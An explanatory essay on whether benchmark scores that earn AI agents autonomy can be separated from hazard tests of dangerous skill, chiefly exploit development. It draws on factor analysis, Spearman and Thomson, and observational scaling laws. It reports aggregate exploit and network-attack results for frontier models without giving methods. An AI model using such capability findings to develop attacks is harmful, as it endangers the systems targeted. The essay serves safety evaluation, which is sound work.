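# Whether the AI capabilities that earn autonomy and those that signal danger can be measured separately

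## Permission tests, hazard tests and the ways they could be separate

AI developers, their customers and governments test AI models before deciding how to use them. Most of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way so that anyone can compare models. A software benchmark might consist of several hundred real bugs from public projects, and a model's score is the share it fixes. Developers also test for skills that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Doing useful work well is a reason to trust a model with more, but skill at dangerous tasks is a reason to restrict it. Results on the two kinds of test tend to rise together, and it is not obvious how far they can be separated.

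This matters most for AI agents. An agent is a system, now usually a language model connected to software tools, that works through a task in many steps, such as running a program, reading the output and choosing what to do next. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, distinguishes an agent's autonomy (how far it acts without its user's involvement) from its capability (how well it performs on benchmarks). People largely decide how much autonomy to give an agent. But the survey notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so in practice people base much of that decision on test scores.

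### One agent, two uses of its results

A *permission test* is an evaluation in which a good result leads people to give an AI agent more autonomy, access or responsibility. For example, a company might have an agent fix bugs in its software, with an engineer approving every change at first. If the fixes work, the company lets the agent merge small changes by itself, then run overnight, and then use the credentials for live systems.

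Several proposals would formalise the procedure for granting autonomy. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent gains autonomy one skill at a time. Each promotion requires evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation, and the system automatically withdraws the promotion if quality drops. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that third parties issue certificates based on a documented case that the agent behaves at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. Such a case is evidence of what the agent tends to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) ties an agent's authority to current evidence, operating conditions and the risk tolerance of the people affected, and treats the ability to perform an action as insufficient grounds for permission.

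To fix a security bug, the repair agent must find and understand a flaw, and the same understanding is useful to someone who wants to break in. A *hazard test* is an evaluation where people treat a good result as a reason for restrictions, because the skill could cause serious harm. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's skill at turning flaws into working attacks as one of the main reasons. Not every impressive skill is dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. A hazard test must therefore specify a harm and the actor behind it, in addition to the tasks that make up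 an ordinary benchmark.

Both uses require a *threshold*, the score at which people grant a permission or begin a restriction. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published safety policies of twelve AI companies with an ideal in which thresholds come as if-then pairs. If an indicator of risk reaches a given level, the company must bring its protections to a matching level or, if it cannot, pause. The actual policies were much vaguer, and often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

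People infer a model's skill at software repair from test results rather than observing it directly. An ability inferred from results on several tests is called a *latent score*. The *general score* is the single latent score that best summarises a model's results across many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method of this kind that gives each model one number. The paper concedes that a model may lead in coding and trail in another domain, but finds that the single number predicts most benchmark scores well.

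### The example in real numbers

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, is close to the imagined repair agent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* claims that it has the best results of any model on Frontier-Bench, which the company uses to measure software engineering. The natural comparison is Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. The two models score about the same on Anthropic's general index, with 162.1 for Opus 5 and 161.3 for Mythos 5, and each score has an error margin of several points.

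The hazard results cover both finding a vulnerability, which means locating a flaw in a program, and developing an exploit, which means working out inputs that use the flaw to make the program do something unauthorised. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that an attacker needs to do both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with Opus 5, gives results on each for Opus 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8. One test uses open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a public bug-hunting programme, and the other starts from known crashes in the Firefox browser.

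| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: share of targets with at least a memory-safety crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: complete exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 |

So two models with the same general score are equally good at finding flaws but differ widely in their ability to exploit them. The example is less clear-cut because not every hazard test shows this gap. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested an earlier version of Opus 5 in simulated attacks on whole networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking small, weakly defended networks.

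### Four senses of "separately"

"Can the useful and the dangerous skill be measured separately?" is at least four questions, and it is easy to slide from one to another. The two could be separate:

1. *in content*: the permission test and the hazard test consist of different tasks;
2. *in information*: the hazard test reveals something about a model that its general score does not;
3. *in training*: developers can change one skill without changing the other;
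4. *in practice*: some real models pass the permission threshold and stay below the hazard threshold.

Separating two tests by content is easiest but least informative, because a repair test and an exploit test may have no task in common and still rank models in the same order. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks by rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank models identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so rankings were only somewhat less similar when the tests covered different subjects.

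The same test content can also yield two different pieces of information. Anthropic grades results on the OSS-Fuzz tasks from a simple crash up to full control of the program, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5 tie at the lowest grade but differ at the highest. Four exploits against thirteen is a small count, but the Firefox gap is hard to attribute to chance. Two models can only illustrate the possibility, though. Establishing that tests are separate in information requires many models and a criterion for separation. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) sets out two possible criteria. A group of tests might count as separate if it forms a latent score of its own, or if several latent scores predict its results better than one general score does. Zhu applied both criteria to benchmarks of paid professional work, which failed the first and passed the second by a modest margin.

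Scores from finished models provide little evidence about whether developers could separate the two kinds of capability in training. Anthropic states that it intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, but complete Firefox exploits still rose from 22 with Opus 4.8 to 131 with Opus 5. Something other than the avoided training probably accounts for a good part of the remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, because *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these skills either. Developers can also try to remove a skill rather than just avoid teaching it. ITPro reports that Anthropic experimented with this on an earlier model, Opus 4.7, trying to "differentially reduce" its cyber capabilities.

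Suppose such a method worked perfectly, but no developer used it because customers who do security work want the skill. (They do want it. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, announced in November 2026, presents a model that the company trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes for them.) Exploit scores would then follow the general score exactly across all released models. A statistician would find no extra information in the exploit scores, even though developers could have separated the two skills at any time.

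In practice, separation depends on where people set the thresholds for granting autonomy and imposing restrictions. If repair skill and exploit skill both follow the general score exactly, and a company grants overnight autonomy at 140 while restrictions begin at 155, then every model between those scores is useful enough to trust and too weak to restrict. A test of either skill would predict the other, and perhaps training could not improve one without the other, but the company would still have a safe agent until models improved past 155. Something like this seems to have happened in early 2026. Carlini and colleagues recall that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. It produced two working Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 when the experiment was re-run.

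Whether Opus 5 would be restricted depends on where the hazard threshold is set. It produced a complete exploit in 52% of the Firefox trials, and Mythos 5 did so in 88%. A threshold of 50% would restrict both models, while one of 75% would restrict only Mythos 5. If the hazard threshold is low enough, or the permission threshold high enough, no model will pass the permission test without also crossing the hazard threshold, even where the skills are separate in information and in training.

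Safeguards, such as refusals, automatic filters and limits on access, restrict the use of a skill without removing it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 is the same model as the widely released Claude Fable 5, without some of the safeguards. Despite the headline, Fable 5 still has the cyber capabilities behind its filters. Anthropic runs its exploit tests with the filters off, so the two products should score the same on them. In the running example, a repair agent must look for flaws in source code. Opus 5's filters allow this but block requests to generate exploits.

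### How useful and dangerous skills are related

The prospects for separation also depend on the danger in question, because useful and dangerous skills stand in at least three different relations.

Sometimes the same skill both earns autonomy and signals danger. An agent that can work unattended for a week is worth more than one that needs help every hour, but it is also harder to supervise. AI research is the clearest case. Under Anthropic's policy, a model would reach the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace the company's entire research staff at up to five times the cost, or if AI dramatically sped up the pace of progress. A model that met the first condition would also have passed about the most demanding permission test an employer could devise. The content of the two kinds of test doesn't differ much here either. One task in Anthropic's hazard suite is to make a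 piece of numerical code run faster, which is ordinary paid engineering. Opus 5 made it run 449 times faster, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold gain with 40 hours of human effort. Recent models beat the human standard on all but two tasks in the suite, so Anthropic can no longer use it to rule out the danger. The company now relies mainly on its own researchers' experience that Opus 5 is not close to replacing them, and also consults the general index.

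Software repair and exploitation apply a shared skill to different targets. In both, the agent reads the code, guesses where it might fail, runs the program to check, and revises the guess. An agent doing repair then writes a patch, while one doing exploitation turns the flaw into a tool and combines several such tools into an attack. Carlini and colleagues write that the same improvements made Mythos Preview better at both patching and exploiting. More recently, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how two general-purpose OpenAI models took over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run. AISI says the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and built and repaired tools, a description that would fit a good debugging session equally well. The test had no defenders on duty, and a misconfigured router gave the models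 a better start than AISI intended, so it does not establish that they could do the same to a real company. Repair and exploitation remain separate only in the last steps, where Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ.

Biology and chemistry look like the best candidates for separation because the hazард depends on specialised knowledge. A repair agent doesn't need to know how to grow a virus, so a developer could in principle leave that knowledge out without making the agent worse at software work. Physical constraints also help because, as CSIS points out, a model can supply laboratory guidance but not materials. The case for separation is weaker for the gravest version of the danger. Anthropic has one threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known weapons, and a higher one for replacing the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones.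 On automated tests relevant to the higher threshold, Opus 5 matched Mythos 5. Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 more capable, partly because of a small trial in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins without help. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in another, stuck in loops of checking its own work. Three runs are weak evidence, but Opus 5 fell short in sustained independent work, which permission tests reward, so the ability to carry out a long project may not be separable even if the knowledge is.

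### One deep ability or many trained together

There are two possible explanations for why scores rise together. A single underlying ability may drive them all, so that a developer who improves it improves everything, including exploitation. Or there may be many separate abilities that rise together because developers pay to train them all. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls these the "deep" and "contingent" possibilities, and observes that benchmark scores would look much the same under either.

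If one ability underlies all of the repair agent's skills, a hazard test with new content adds little information, no training method will remove exploitation without harming repair, and a company can only hope for models that fall between its thresholds while such models still exist. If those skills depend on many separate abilities, the correlation between repair and exploit scores is a by-product of what developers chose to train, and different choices could change it.

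*AI Cartography* (2026) expresses the most extreme version of each view as a statistical model. In the first model, a single ability accounts for everything the benchmarks have in common. The second gives each benchmark its own unrelated ability, which would mean that benchmark scores don't correlate. They do correlate, so the second model serves only as a baseline, and anyone who believes in many abilities has to add something that moves them together, such as developers' budgets. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) borrows an intermediate view from a theory of human intelligence in which abilities are correlated but separable, and broad skills draw on overlapping sets of narrower ones.

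The results for Opus 5 give some support to each side. Its exploit skill rose steeply even though Anthropic kept cyber tasks out of its training, as we would expect if a single underlying ability were responsible. But it trails Mythos 5 by 90 Firefox exploits at the same general score, which is hard to explain by a single ability.

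## What correlated scores can and cannot prove

To find out whether test scores reflect one ability or many, researchers collect results from dozens of models and study how the scores correlate. A correlation of 0.8 between repair and exploit scores would not prove that the two skills will always come together, because skills with no direct connection can correlate that strongly. Even if the connection is real, it could have several causes, and a company may still be able to find an agent that is useful and not too dangerous.

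### The one-factor model

The simplest model of correlated tests assumes that they have one general score in common and nothing else. It puts every test on a standard scale, where the average AI model scores 0 and the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is 1. For each test,

score = loading × general score + remainder.

The *loading* is how strongly the test depends on the general score. The remainder consists of luck and whatever only that test measures, and it is independent of the remainders of other tests. Statisticians call a latent score in such a model a *factor*.

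Since the remainders are independent, two tests can correlate only through the general score, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings. Suppose a repair test has a loading of 0.90 and an exploit test one of 0.85. The model predicts a correlation of 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. If the observed correlation is 0.80, the surplus of 0.035 looks negligible, but little variation is left for it to come from. The general score accounts for the square of each loading, which is 81% of the variance in repair scores and 72% in exploit scores. The surplus has to come from the other 19% and 28%. Scaling it accordingly gives the *partial correlation*, the correlation that remains between two tests when a third quantity stays fixed:

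(0.80 − 0.765) / √(0.19 × 0.2775) ≈ 0.15.

Models that are better at repair than their general score predicts also tend to be slightly better at exploitation than it predicts. The link is weak. With 30 models, the usual 95% interval for the correlation would run from about −0.23 to 0.49, which includes zero, so the link might not exist.

Even with a loading of 0.85, AI models with the same general score can differ substantially on an exploit test. The part of the exploit score that the general factor doesn't explain has a standard deviation of √0.2775, or about 0.53, which is more than half the standard deviation of all exploit scores. A gap like the one between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same general score, is therefore compatible with a one-factor model as long as it appears on a single test. The one-factor model fails if the same AI models score higher than their general scores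 predict on several exploit tests, because then the unexplained parts aren't independent. Mythos 5 leads on both the OSS-Fuzz and the Firefox exploits, which is weak evidence of a second factor.

This way of thinking goes back to a study of schoolboys. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared boys' marks in four school subjects with their musical talent and their ability to tell two pitches apart. If one factor is responsible for all the correlations, then any two subjects should correlate with the remaining ones in a constant ratio, namely the ratio of their loadings. The table he published comes close:

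| | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Ratio | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.11 |

Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate only because they all draw on some "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He made an exception for activities that closely resemble each other. When he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, about 74% of what the Latin pair had in common was also common to the French pair, and the other 26% was specific to each language. Repair and exploitation are probably similar enough to share something beyond that common function, so a small partial correlation between them would be unsurprising.

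### Noise

Luck in a test lowers its correlation with everything else. Spearman worked out how to correct for this, and demonstrated it with target practice. A man and a woman each shot repeatedly at a series of numbered bands. The man's results correlated with the woman's at only 0.52. But the man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36, so neither was a very consistent shot. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of these two consistencies gives

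0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36) ≈ 1.00,

and the two had in fact been aiming at the same bands.

An exploit test that correlates at 0.52 with a repair test might be measuring the same ability unreliably. Hazard tests are especially prone to this problem when they depend on a few rare successes, like the four and thirteen complete exploits on OSS-Fuzz. A low correlation is weak evidence that the abilities are separate until someone has run the hazard test twice on the same models and reported how well the results agree. Even then, correcting the correlation for unreliability can go wrong, because the estimates of consistency contain errors of their own. In two of Spearman's own calculations, the correction gave impossible correlations of 1.01 and 1.04.

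Noise in the general score, by contrast, makes tests look more closely linked than they are. With the same loadings of 0.90 and 0.85, repair and exploitation would correlate at 0.765 if they shared nothing beyond general ability. Analysts can't observe general ability directly, so they have to estimate it. Even if the estimate correlates with true general ability at 0.95, which would be very good, holding the estimate fixed leaves a partial correlation of about 0.24. That is larger than the 0.15 in the earlier example, and it comes entirely from error in the estimate.

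Many analyses of AI benchmarks use *principal components* instead of factors. These are weighted sums of test scores, each chosen to capture as much as possible of the variation between models that earlier components haven't captured. They are easier to compute than factors but don't account for measurement error. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the resulting abilities are hard to interpret and fit the particular benchmarks too closely, including their quirks.

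### Generations of models

Suppose that repair and exploit skill are unrelated among models of the same generation, but each new generation improves equally at both. If differences between generations contribute a variance of 4 to each skill, and differences within a generation contribute a variance of 1, independently for each skill, then the skills share 4 of a total variance of 5. Their correlation across all generations is 4/5 = 0.8. Yet among models of the same generation, knowing how well one repairs software would not help predict how well it exploits flaws.

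In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) objects to treating AI models like people taking an intelligence test. Human test-takers are roughly a sample from a population, but developers design each model to beat its predecessors and tune it with known benchmarks in mind. Early models do badly across the benchmarks and later ones do well, which inflates the correlations between scores. Model size can have a similar effect. Kearns found that the dominant factor in a large set of benchmark results was mostly a proxy for a model's number of parameters (its adjustable values).

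Holding release date or model size fixed can remove too much. If general ability is what makes newer models better at both skills, adjusting for release date also removes much of the effect of general ability. Adjusting can also raise a correlation. In Spearman's school data, allowing for age raised the correlation between class rank and pitch discrimination from 0.45 to 0.69. Older boys ranked higher in class but were no better at telling pitches apart, so differences in age had masked part of the link.

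Looking only at the best current models also lowers the correlation between tests, because these models differ little in general ability. Two tests with loadings of 0.90 and 0.85 on general ability correlate at 0.765 across the full range of models. Among models whose general scores have only a quarter of the usual variance, the same tests correlate at about 0.45, although neither the tests nor the skills have changed.

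The right correlation to use depends on the question. A company choosing among current agents needs the correlation within a generation, while a government preparing for next year's models has more use for the correlation pooled across generations, provided developers keep improving both skills together.

Saturated tests can also distort correlations. A test saturates when most models score near its maximum, and the differences between their scores disappear. Krakauer points out that researchers then replace the test, so the set of informative benchmarks keeps changing and comparisons over time get harder. Hazard tests often have the reverse problem at first, because nearly every model scores zero. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues that a zero seldom means a model has no ability at all. Opus 4.8 produced no complete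 exploits on OSS-Fuzz, and a far weaker model would also have scored zero. If every model in a sample scores zero, exploit scores can't rise and fall with repair scores, and the two skills may look unrelated until some models are strong enough to score above zero.

### Many possible causes of one factor

Even if an analyst has dealt with all of this and a single factor still accounts for almost all the variation in scores, that factor need not be a thing inside the models, such as a central ability that all the tests draw on. *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916) showed this with dice.

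Thomson imagined ten tests whose marks depended on 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards one test each, and the other 36 each counted towards several, but never more than five. For each of 36 imaginary boys, he and his students threw all the dice and added up those that counted towards each test. One test used 20 dice and another 21, with five in common, which gives a correlation of 5/√(20 × 21) ≈ 0.24. He then applied Spearman's check for a general factor, a statistic that should equal 1 if such a factor exists. It averaged 1.04, and 1.01 on a stricter version, even though no die counted towards every test.

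A larger class wouldn't have helped much. Thomson also calculated the correlations for a set of tests that did have a general factor, and they differed from his own by only 0.016 on average. He reckoned that it would take more than a thousand subjects to have any hope of telling the two apart. (Krakauer's dataset has 39 AI models.)

Spearman objected that the arrangement of the dice was contrived. Thomson agreed that it wasn't random, but replied that Spearman's method would still accept it and many others like it. He also warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction, since his dice had refuted only Spearman's proof of it. He later developed the idea into a theory in which each test samples from many small mental "bonds", and tests correlate because their samples overlap. A century later, the question is still largely unresolved. *Measuring mental capacity* compares a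 modern version of the theory with Spearman's and finds the two statistically indistinguishable, though they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

Overlapping steps seem a plausible explanation for the repair agent's correlated scores. If the steps that repair and exploitation share make up most of each job, the scores will correlate highly even without a central ability.

Skills might also correlate because they help each other grow. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), borrowed the mathematics of ecosystems to describe this possibility, which they call mutualism. In their model a person has a number of mental processes, such as memory and language, and each grows until it reaches a limit. The limit depends partly on the process's own resources and partly on support from the others. Better memory, for example, makes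 it easier to learn good strategies, and good strategies make better use of memory. When growth stops, each process has settled at

level = own resources + support × (sum of the other processes' levels).

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each. They drew each person's resources for each process independently, so someone with good resources for memory was no more likely to have them for language, and they made every pair of processes support each other with a strength of 0.05. The final levels still correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted them well. The results looked almost the same in a second simulation, where they removed the mutual support and made the resources correlate at 0.5, as though one underlying quantity affected them all.

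Psychologists have not widely accepted either alternative. Van der Maas and colleagues list standard objections to the overlap theory. One is that brain damage sometimes destroys a single ability, whereas if abilities widely shared components, it should cause a general decline. Mutualism predicts that the general factor strengthens during childhood, because skills support each other as they grow. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this in 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90, found only a weak increase up to about age ten, and attributed much or all of it to differences in the number of subtests. Evidence about human brains may not apply to language models. For AI models, Krakauer suggests that the correlations could reflect a shared mechanism, such as the same basic architecture and training objective, or merely shared training text and the tendency of later models to be better.

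These explanations make different predictions about what happens when a developer tries to train exploitation out of a repair agent. If one central ability accounts for nearly all of the performance in both, repair will suffer too. If the skills merely overlap, the developer could remove the part that only exploitation uses, such as combining several flaws into an attack, and leave repair untouched. Under mutualism, the other abilities decline too, but by much less. With the simulation's numbers, taking one unit of resources away from one process lowers its final level by about 1.14 and that of each of the other fifteen by about 0.19. The correlations might have looked the same in all of these cases before the removal, so only attempting it would produce evidence that distinguishes between them.

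### Choosing the axes

When a study finds more than one factor, their meaning depends partly on convention. Suppose two factors account for everything that repair and exploit scores have in common. An analyst might describe them as general ability and a contrast between fixing and attacking. Another analyst can turn the axes by 45 degrees and get a repair ability and an exploit ability, which are uncorrelated with each other:

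| | General ability | Fixing versus attacking | Repair ability | Exploit ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair test | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Exploit test | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.28 | 0.85 |

Multiplying the two tests' loadings on each factor and adding the products gives the correlation between the tests. The first description gives 0.80 × 0.80 − 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.48, and the second gives the same correlation, apart from rounding, so no set of scores could show which description is right. Yet the first seems to show that general ability dominates, and the second that the useful and the dangerous skill are separate.

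Principal component analysis does not solve the problem. It always picks the axis with the most variation first, but a developer has no particular reason to expect training to move models along the axes it picks. The first axis and its share of the variance also depend on which tests are included. If an analyst adds five more coding benchmarks to a set, the first component will give more weight to coding.

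### Whether two tests measure two things

Psychologists met the practical version of this question whenever someone proposed a new trait and a test for it. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, observed that a test can fail by agreeing too well with tests of other traits. They proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and comparing all the correlations. They set four conditions:

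1. Two measures of the same trait by different methods correlate substantially.
2. They correlate more highly than measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. They correlate more highly than measures of different traits by the same method.
4. The traits relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method is used.

Tests fail the third condition most often. Campbell and Fiske re-examined a study that had measured hunger and thirst in laboratory animals with an activity wheel and an obstruction box. On the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87, about as highly as repeated measurements of either one. Hunger on the wheel correlated with hunger in the box at only 0.48. The wheel scores apparently reflected how animals behave in wheels. A well-known test of "social intelligence" also failed the condition. Three of its parts correlated with each other at between 0.23 and 0.31, but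 each correlated at least as highly with the part of an ordinary mental test that used the same kind of task.

To apply this to the repair agent, someone would have to test repair and exploitation each in two ways: in long tasks with software tools and, for example, in written questions about code. Suppose scores on the two long tasks correlate at 0.9, while scores on the two exploitation tests correlate at 0.6. Then the long exploitation task mostly measures how well a model handles long tasks, and its high correlation with the repair task would be no evidence that knowing how to fix a flaw is the same as knowing how to exploit it.

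The exploit test could be a good measure of danger even if it isn't separate from the permission test. Campbell and Fiske say that the line between trait and method depends on the tester's purpose. For a researcher studying what models know about exploits, the ability to keep working for hours contaminates the score. But a government worried about real attacks should want the score to include that ability, because an attacker needs it too.

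Measurement error can distort these comparisons. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent revision of the method, applies Campbell and Fiske's logic to correlations between latent scores, which come from a statistical model that accounts for this error.

### From a correlation to a decision

A company that wants a capable agent below the hazard threshold needs to know how many such agents exist. Suppose scores on both tests follow a normal distribution, and half of all models score above each threshold. If the correlation is r, the share of models earning autonomy that stay below the hazard threshold is 1/2 − arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians. At a correlation of 0.5, this share is 33%. At 0.8, which most people would call very high, 20% of the models that earn autonomy would still escape restriction.

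Moving the hazard threshold changes the result far more than changing the correlation does. The right-hand column puts it one standard deviation higher:

| Correlation | Below hazard threshold, both at the median | Below hazard threshold, hazard threshold one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 69% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 68% |
| 1 | 0% | 68% |

With the higher restriction threshold, about two thirds of the models that pass the permission threshold remain unrestricted, even if the scores are perfectly correlated. These models score between the two thresholds, like those between 140 and 155 in the earlier example.

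As models improve, though, few of the new ones eventually fall in this band. If the correlation stays perfect and both thresholds stay where they are in the right-hand column, a one-standard-deviation improvement in the average model cuts the share of permission-passers below the hazard threshold from 68% to 41%. After a second standard deviation the share is 14%, and after a third it is 2%. A company can keep using an older model that is in the band, but it gives up whatever the newer ones do better. With a lower correlation, more of the new models that pass the permission threshold stay below the hazard threshold, so the correlation matters more as the average rises.

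It is harder to predict how long the band will stay open than the arithmetic suggests. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, scores on a general index put models in roughly the right order, but the distances between them depend on an assumed curve that converts benchmark results into ability. The order is enough to tell whether a model is between two thresholds on the same scale, but not whether the 15 points from 140 to 155 represent a large or small increase in what an attacker could do. A forecast of when models will cross the band also assumes that the index will keep rising at its past rate, which depends partly on which new benchmarks people decide to build.

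## Studies that find one dominant dimension in benchmark scores

Researchers have run this kind of analysis on language models since 2023. Although the studies used different tests and anywhere from fewer than 30 to well over a hundred models, most found that one latent score accounts for the majority of the variation between models.

One of these studies, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), also presents a way to turn latent scores into forecasts. Ruan and colleagues wanted a cheaper kind of scaling law. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the resources used to build it, chiefly *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations in its training. Fitting one normally requires training the same kind of model at several sizes, which few researchers can afford. Ruan and colleagues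 instead used around a hundred models of very different sizes that developers had released by 2024.

### From a table of scores to a forecast

A *family* is a set of models that one developer trained by the same recipe at different sizes, such as Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Some recipes get much more out of the same compute than others, so compute is a poor way to compare models in a pool of other people's models from different families. Ruan and colleagues therefore assume that compute determines a model's latent scores, at a rate that differs between families, and that the latent scores determine its results on every test in the same way for all families.

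The analysis began with a table of scores for 77 base models, from 21 families, on eight benchmarks. A base model has been trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, truthfulness, programming and languages other than English.

The first principal component of this table accounts for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together account for about 97%. The first component is a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, so it works as a general score. If eight tests had the same spread and every pair correlated at r, the first component would account for (1 + 7r)/8 of the variance, which is 12.5% when the tests are unrelated and 80% when r is about 0.77.

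The paper then relates the general score to training compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. For the smallest Llama-2 model this gives 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²² operations. Within a model family, the general score rises nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to the score. A straight line explains over 90% of the variation in each family examined. This is less impressive than it sounds, because many families have only three to five sizes, and a line can easily fit so few points well.

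The last step predicts a model's score on a new task from its three components, c₁, c₂ and c₃:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + b₃c₃))

The researchers estimate the constants a, b₁, b₂ and b₃ separately for each task, using models that have already attempted it. The formula gives an S-shaped curve. The score stays near zero while the weighted sum is low, then climbs steeply as the sum increases and levels off near 100%.

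Ruan and colleagues tried this on tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent", such as three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, because scores seemed to jump from chance to high levels at an unpredictable model size. By default, they fitted the curve to the 47 models with no more compute than the smallest Llama-2 and predicted the other 30. Forecasts based on the components were much more accurate than those based on compute, often using models that scored only slightly above chance. They published their curves in May 2024, and the forecasts were still accurate when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the far larger Llama 3.1 405B.

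The forecast was less accurate for transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet. It predicted the general rise in scores but not its exact course, and Ruan and colleagues suspect that their eight benchmarks did not cover the skills involved. Forecasts of exploitation scores could have the same problem. If general benchmarks test most of the skills an exploit needs, a developer could use weak models to forecast when exploit scores will start to rise sharply. But if exploits depend on something that those benchmarks leave out, the forecast could get that timing wrong.

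### What one component leaves out

The second component gives most weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming. Together they account for only about 17% of the variance, but some models' scores on them differ greatly from what their general score would predict. StarCoderBase, a 15.5-billion-parameter model trained specifically on code, solved 34% of the problems on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Llama-2 70B, which was trained with about nine times the compute, solved 30%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing earns 25%, StarCoderBase scored 32% and Llama-2 70B scored 70%.

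Developers had already separated programming from general knowledge in training, even in a set of models where one component accounts for nearly 80% of the variance. This is mathematically possible because each family has its own starting point and slope on each component. Little except scale changes within a family, so it is reasonable to conclude that scaling up a fixed recipe tends to raise the whole set of abilities, but other recipes may raise them in different proportions. StarCoderBase is not evidence that developers could separate repair from exploitation, because those two are much more alike than coding and general knowledge.

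The smaller components mattered for agents. Ruan and colleagues tried to predict the overall scores of instruction-following models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of varied multi-step tasks. They set aside the best 10% of models on each benchmark and fitted the curve to the rest. Their predictions came close to the actual scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and of GPT-4 on AgentBoard, although none of the models used to fit the curve had come near those scores. However, the study lists only 27 instruction-following models, so the best 10% is two or three models.

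The agent forecasts worked best with two or three components, so the general score wasn't enough by itself. The researchers traced the weights back to the original benchmarks and found that HumanEval had a large weight in both forecasts. General knowledge also mattered for AgentBench, and mathematics for AgentBoard.

This could give some encouragement to a company considering letting its repair agent run overnight, because short, cheap tests predict a good deal about how a model will do on longer work. Such tests might predict exploitation just as well, but the study didn't measure it.

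### Three factors, two factors or one

Studies that use factor analysis disagree about the number of factors. The earliest, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), appears to contradict the idea of a single dominant dimension. The researchers analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. A procedure that balances fit against simplicity selected three factors, which the researchers interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning. These account for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance.

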